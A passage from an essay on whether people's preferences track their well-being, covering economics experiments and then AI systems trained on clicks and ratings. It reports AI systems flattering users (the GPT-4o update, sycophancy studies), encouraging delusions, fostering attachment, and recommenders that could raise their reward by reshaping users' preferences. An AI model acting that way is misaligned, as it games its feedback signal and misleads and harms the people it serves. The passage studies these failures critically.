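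A hedonist can take these results as fairly good support for the evidential claim, because people usually choose what they expect to enjoy. The reversals are harder to interpret. A student who picks law over music for her parents' sake doesn't meet Hausman's third condition, since she is not choosing for her own good. A student who picks law because he wants a sense of purpose may be choosing for his own good, if purpose is part of well-being. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because that depends on what well-being includes.

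The 83 per cent figure also has more ordinary limitations. The choices were imaginary, and people may not do what they say they would. One in five students admitted trying to make their answers consistent, which would exaggerate the agreement. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately included choices where they expected happiness to conflict with something else, such as a choice between a convenient option and the right thing to do. Above all, the survey compares choices with predictions of happiness, which can be wrong. The assistant professors who overestimated how much tenure would matter to them would have shown perfect agreement, because they wanted tenure and expected it to make them happier.

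### Paying people to leave social media

To find out whether people are right about what they will enjoy, researchers have to change what those people do and measure the results. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then randomly chose some of the users who would accept about that much or less and paid them to deactivate.

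Deactivating Facebook gave people about an extra hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. At the end they reported slightly higher well-being than the control group, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they still used Facebook less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again.

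By the usual economic measure, then, a typical user would lose $100 worth of well-being by going without Facebook for a month. Yet people who did so reported a small gain in well-being. The price they asked fell afterwards, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, a failure of competent judgement. But part of the $100 may have reflected things the index left out, such as keeping up with the news. Participants also knew they had given up Facebook, so they may have reported the improvement they expected. And because the experiment excluded the people who asked for the most money, it provides little evidence about those who may get the most from Facebook.

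A different problem arises when a product's value depends on who else uses it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed on. Students had reason to answer truthfully because their answers might be carried out. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

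These students could meet all of Hausman's conditions. Each may know exactly what TikTok is like, judge correctly that being the only one without it would be lonely, and choose for her own good. Her choice is then good evidence that using TikTok is better for her than being left out, but not that she is better off than she would be if nobody used it, because she never had that option. To find out whether TikTok benefits its users, an economist therefore has to ask whether they would prefer that nobody used it, which is a choice they never get to make.

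In both experiments, researchers had to rely on what people said about their lives or about what they would pay. If an odd mood or a wish to please the researcher affects both sets of answers, the two can agree and both be wrong. This is especially worrying for people who have adapted to deprivation, like the labourer who wants only two meals a day.

### How much benefit a weak proxy delivers

Gabriel calls preferences a very weak proxy for things such as happiness, but even a weak proxy can be useful. Suppose that a woman is choosing among 100 ways to spend a free evening. We give each one a score P for how strongly she prefers it and a score B for how much it would benefit her. Both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We assume that they are jointly normal, which implies that each follows a bell curve, and that they have a correlation ρ. The expected benefit of an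 option that she prefers with strength p is then

E(B | P = p) = ρp.

The highest of 100 scores drawn from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ = 0.5, her favourite evening has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. An adviser who could see the benefits directly would pick the evening with the highest B, which would give her about 2.5 on average. Choosing by preference gives her only half as much because an evening can rank first partly for reasons unrelated to how good it is for her.

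Half is still much more than the average benefit of an evening picked at random, which is zero. Her favourite turns out worse than the average evening only about 8 per cent of the time. So if nobody else knows much about what is good for her, both she and other people do well to go by her preferences.

This calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the options. Now suppose that businesses redesign ten of the evenings, as a pub might by replacing its quiet back room with slot machines. Each redesigned evening becomes more attractive by 3 and less beneficial by 2. The most attractive of the ten now scores about 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 on average, whereas the most attractive of the other 90 scores about 2.5. She therefore almost always picks a redesigned evening, and her expected benefit is about

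0.5 × 1.5 − 2 = −1.25.

Following her preferences now makes her much worse off than choosing at random, which would give her an average of −0.2.

If businesses redesign only one of the hundred evenings in this way, she will pick it about two times in three, and her expected benefit will be about −0.8. Yet the correlation between preference and benefit across all 100 evenings would still be about 0.41, because the other 99 are unchanged. An economist who checked that correlation would conclude that her preferences tracked benefit almost as well as before. But she picks the evening she most prefers, and one designed to attract her is much more likely than any other to be that evening.

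These numbers are invented, and real sellers often attract customers by making things better for them, as when a restaurant fills its tables by hiring a good cook. But the example shows that we need to answer Sarch's question about reliability for the options people actually choose, and that an average over all the options they could have chosen may be badly misleading. It also shows why preferences can be a good guide in one market and a bad one in another, even for the same person on the same day.

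### Reasons to respect preferences that do not benefit people

Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that the best reason for policy to respond to people's preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit them. When they are not, he thinks there is little reason to satisfy them. This may seem to invite paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Many philosophers and economists think there are strong reasons to let people have their way even when it does them no good.

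One of John Stuart Mill's classic arguments against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859) is that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere will probably do it badly. Because this is an argument about evidence, it is strong when a neighbour wants to choose someone's friends, but weak when a pharmacist can see that Ron has asked for the wrong medicine.

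Mill also thought it valuable for people to live in their own way, even if another way would be better in other respects. People who never make choices don't develop the ability to judge or the strength to stick to a decision. He counted individuality as an element of well-being, so this is also partly an argument about benefit, but the benefit comes from choosing. A young man who marries the wrong person may benefit from having made the decision himself, even though the marriage does him no good.

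Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. If the bridge is merely risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill's distinction roughly matches Hausman's first condition, since a man who crosses is choosing the danger only if he knows about it.

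Other writers defend people's authority over their own lives without claiming that having it makes them better off. Suppose a woman refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and her doctor is sure she will die without it. Most doctors would accept her refusal without first trying to work out whether her religion was good for her. If autonomy gives them a reason to accept it, that reason remains even if all three of Hausman's conditions fail to some degree. Hersch mentions respect for autonomy as one possible reason for governments to use preferences, and adds that preferences may be easier to measure or to handle mathematically. He points out that none of these reasons makes preferences a better measure of *well-being*.

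Respect for autonomy is also less of a problem for Hausman than it may seem. It gives the doctor a reason not to force the transfusion on the woman, but it doesn't give anyone much reason to provide whatever she would like. If she also wanted an expensive herbal treatment that does nothing, a health service could refuse to pay for it without violating her autonomy. Hausman is discussing which preferences policy should satisfy, and he could agree that governments should often leave people alone even where there is no reason to help them get what they want.

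The economist Robert Sugden disagrees with him more deeply. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should stop advising an imaginary planner who wants to make people better off, and instead ask what arrangements individuals could all accept as being to their advantage. He thinks they would accept arrangements that let them get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for. On this view, opportunity is what matters, and an economist does not need to know whether people's preferences are informed, self-interested or even consistent.

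For example, a woman might take cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the canteen. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who call their approach libertarian paternalism, would put the fruit at the front, so that she is more likely to take it but can still have cake. Hausman considers her choice poor evidence of which would benefit her. Sugden would ask only whether she can have whichever she wants when she gets there. If she takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, she has had what she wanted on both days, and he sees no reason why she must justify choosing differently.

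Economists can apply Sugden's proposal without purifying anyone's preferences or deciding what well-being is. The difficulty is that people sometimes want fewer opportunities. The Philippine smokers put money in a locked account to make smoking more costly for themselves, and a gambler may ask a casino to refuse him entry for a year. Sugden could reply that being able to sign such an agreement is itself an opportunity. But if the gambler signs in January and demands entry in March, the casino cannot preserve both his opportunity to bind himself and his opportunity to gamble.

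## AI systems trained on choices and ratings

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's choices and ratings, so their developers rely on the link between preference and benefit every time a system picks a video or answers a question. The engineers who run a website usually know only what a user has clicked on, whereas a casino that turns a gambler away knows that he asked in January to be kept out.

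A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. It predicts how likely the user is to respond to each item and puts the most promising ones at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Each response helps improve the next prediction. Such a system records revealed preferences, because it treats what people do as a sign of what they want to see.

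A chatbot first learns to continue text, and developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second program, called a preference model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these picks. For two answers A and B, the standard assumption is that

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

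If people pick answer A over answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this kind of formula treats people as nearly rational choosers who make random errors. If people systematically favour flattering answers, the formula counts the flattery as quality.

When people rate an AI system's answer, they state a preference only about the answer, usually before they have acted on it. A patient can say whether an explanation of her symptoms was clear and reassuring, but she may not find out for months whether it was right.

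### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommender to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may have been eating without thinking, and may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

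They turn this into a model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site at all, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self has lost interest. The model takes the reflective self's preferences to be the user's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
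- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. On average, therefore,

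items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

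An engineer who sees only how long people stay cannot tell the last two rows apart, though the user gains nothing from one and a great deal from the other. If the engineer makes the content more moreish than in the third row, the user quits, even though every measurement had been improving until then. This would explain why people who spend hours a day on a site sometimes delete their accounts without warning.

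Moreish content is not always bad for people, because it may also be worth more to them. If v = 2 + 0.4p in the example, the benefit rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. Visits keep getting longer until p is about 0.93, by which point the benefit has disappeared.

The problem arises in this model even though the platform is designed only to benefit its users. Real companies also seek advertising revenue, and may serve their users less well. The model assumes that the reflective self is the better judge of what is good for a person. This is reasonable for crisps, but Emily's restlessness on her chemistry course was probably a better guide to her good than her considered judgement. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit. A man who always expects to look for just five minutes could keep returning to a site that makes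 him worse off.

### Comparing what people click on with what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

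They preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the political tweets in the other set. The engagement-ranked tweets also made people feel worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than without it.

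Clicks still carried some information about what people wanted, since ignoring them and showing the latest tweets would have pleased people slightly less. They were misleading mainly for political tweets, perhaps because people reply to insults they would rather not have read.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by what the person had said they wanted. This selection was less angry, but mostly because it left out tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People may sincerely want to read only those who agree with them, and may even enjoy it, but this doesn't show that it benefits them. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. A platform with millions might find civil opponents whom people would be glad to read.

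### Flattery that people rate highly

Asking people to rate answers avoids having to guess their opinions from their clicks, but they may rate an answer more highly because it flatters them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said, including plainly bad ideas, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. People who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

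Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common it is in 11 models from several companies. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

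Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot treated their conduct as justified rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. But they also rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

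One weakness of the experiment is that the second chatbot's instructions described the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may reflect people's dislike of being scolded. The experiment also measured intentions and didn't follow people to see whether they lost friends. Someone who refuses to apologise may mainly harm the person they owe the apology to.

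There is better reason to think that flattery fails the users themselves. People called the flattering chatbot objective and fair about as often as the other one. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants an honest outside view, and these people wrongly believed they had received one. They resemble Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine. A desire theorist can agree that flattery served them badly, because they rated an answer highly without getting what they wanted from it.

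In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Using software that summarises conversations while protecting users' privacy, they searched for exchanges that could lead people to believe falsehoods, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false belief, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

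The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to give feedback on. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started giving feedback.

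In about 50 instances, users sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and often regretted it at once. A typical complaint was "It wasn't me." The study does not show that people give high ratings to what they later regret, because it did not follow the same people from rating to regret. It could also detect regret only when someone mentioned it in the same conversation.

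Later regret would be an imperfect replacement for ratings. In about 50 other instances, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other delusions that Claude had encouraged. Some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most kept believing them and expressed no regret. A developer who trained a chatbot to avoid causing regret would have learned about the embarrassing messages but missed most of the delusions.

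### Systems that change the preferences they serve

A chatbot may also create demand for itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were 5.83 percentage points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Versions that sought a relationship only moderately had the largest effect. With use, people found these conversations less appealing but grew more attached, which resembles the wanting without liking that researchers have found in some addictions. People who felt more distress at parting from the chatbot were also more likely to want such company again. This last result is only a correlation, and loneliness could explain both.

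If a system can change what people want, it may be able to raise its score by making them easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this possibility with a model in which the reward for an action depends on the person's state of mind. Let a₀, a₁ and so on be the system's successive actions, and let θ₀, θ₁ and so on be the person's state of mind at each step. A recommender that maximises engagement over time in effect maximises

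R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

where each action gets the score that the person would give it at the time.

In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every round therefore totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds and 800 over ten. If leaving him alone scores 0, the recommender does better by converting him.

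This way of scoring counts each preference only while the person has it, as the concurrence requirement does. That requirement gave sensible results for the man who came to prefer easy listening, whose tastes changed without anyone's interference. It gives a bad result for Bob because the system that earns the points also controls his tastes.

We could instead score every action by Bob's original preferences. Each showing would then score −100, so the recommender would leave him alone. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the recommender would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues worry that a therapy chatbot built this way would encourage a patient's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when treatment began. We could also make the system plan only one step ahead, so that it counts the initial −100 but not the later gains. This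 would protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that short planning can create other incentives to influence people.

We cannot tell from the scores alone which changes are bad. Suppose a boy hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. His scores could be the same as Bob's, but many people would want a tutor to persist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. They find that each rule either allows influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage without a general theory when they help friends whose wishes change.

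It is uncertain how much recommenders change people's lasting preferences in practice. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. They note that this kind of experiment could miss indirect effects, such as writers learning to produce the angry posts that a ranking promotes.

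Some later work tries to judge the preference changes themselves. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should regulate how their systems influence preferences, aiming for changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good evidence rather than manipulation. These conditions would rule out Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false. They are less helpful with the billionaire's pill, because someone who knew all the facts might still endorse the change only after taking it. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) observes that economists face a difficulty because choices are no longer independent evidence of welfare once a system has helped to produce the wants behind them.

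### What developers might aim at instead

Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, defends preferences as the right aim, but he means something much broader than clicks or ratings. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life they might lead, and choosing the life they would prefer. He uses "preference" to mean a ranking of whole futures like these. No single choice reveals such a ranking, so Russell thinks a machine should stay uncertain about what people prefer, treat their behaviour as evidence, and let them correct it or switch it off.

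This works well for the guest at the party, who would presumably prefer a future in which the host puts the crisps away. But people's preferences between whole futures also reflect what they want for others. The mother who took a second job might choose the film in which she is tired and her child goes to school, so a machine that satisfied her preference might not benefit her. Russell also needs to specify which Bob should watch the films.

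Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on, rather than to satisfy preferences. They think a system can still reasonably learn a reward function for a narrow task, if people are willing to weigh everything that matters in that task on a single scale.

We often judge people by what their role requires. A good accountant does not tell clients that their books are in order just because they would like to hear it, and she needs no theory of well-being to know this. The same standard explains what was wrong with the GPT-4o update. The standard is less useful when people disagree about what the role requires. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who is worried about her health and asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she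 tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Some people would want a good assistant to refuse, while others would think it had no right to.

Other researchers want systems to represent what people value in more detail. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values, and found that most neither define values nor distinguish them clearly from preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference for career over family looks the same in the data whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. It proposes "thick" models of value, which would also represent why people care about things and how their values support one another. An assistant with such a model might recognise that someone who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

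Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. It also requires someone to distinguish values from mere cravings or fashions. They criticise attempts to purify preferences for relying on similar outside judgements, about which information and circumstances matter. Their own proposal makes such judgements openly, but they are just as disputable.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare most current alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, when psychologists learned much more about mental illness than about what makes a life go well. Their account of flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, so it overlaps with Gabriel's list of interests. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind,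 OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who decides what is good for users

Many people would not want employees of AI companies to decide what a good life is. A company that trained a chatbot to promote flourishing could spread its own ideals to hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to them. It would also have a financial interest in concluding that people flourish by using its product.

Laukkonen and colleagues share part of this worry, and reply that users should choose how the system treats them. One person could ask for a system that follows instructions, and another for one that holds them to their long-term goals. This works for people who make a deliberate choice, as the Philippine smokers did when they signed their contracts. But somebody has to decide how the system treats people who never choose. Consent also doesn't settle what to do about Alice, who consented and then changed her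 mind.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should impose only a few requirements on AI systems. Systems should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, even where users would prefer otherwise, but could vary widely in other respects. Kazeev and Phan also warn against replacing high ratings with good outcomes as the thing to reward. If patients are more likely to take a medicine when a chatbot exaggerates its benefits, a chatbot trained to improve their health will learn to exaggerate. Such paternalism deceives people, as flattery does, but for their own good rather than to win their approval. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require systems to be honest whatever benefit deception might bring.

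Requiring AI systems to be honest would deal with much of the flattery in Cheng's experiments without giving developers much say over how people live. It would do little about videos that make people want to keep watching, which can waste someone's evening without telling them anything false.

Developers can't avoid the problem by going back to ratings, because that also means deciding whose judgement counts. Rewarding a thumbs-up puts people's approval at the time ahead of what they might think later. Training on ratings may even encourage the interference that opponents of paternalism fear. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, Claude called users' partners toxic or told users that they must leave them. The users had nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely questioned them, which suggests that some people want a chatbot to tell them how to live.

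OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidelines that reject momentary approval as the only aim. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, say that models should help users rather than flatter them, and should point out apparent mistakes but leave the decision to the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while also helping them find support elsewhere.

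This test is close to an informed-preference theory and has some of the same difficulties. If a chatbot persuades a man of a conspiracy theory, he may reflect on their conversations and be grateful for them. To say that his endorsement doesn't count, Anthropic would have to decide which of his beliefs need correcting first. That is easy if he thinks his dead neighbour is stalking him, but harder if he has adopted a new religion.

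Guidelines also don't guarantee how a model will behave. Developers use them to produce training examples, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central to training. A model may therefore learn both from a rule against flattery and from people who reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave higher scores to answers that carried more of the risks they were studying. The user feedback they examined ends in 2025, so it can't show whether Anthropic's 2026 constitution has made any difference.
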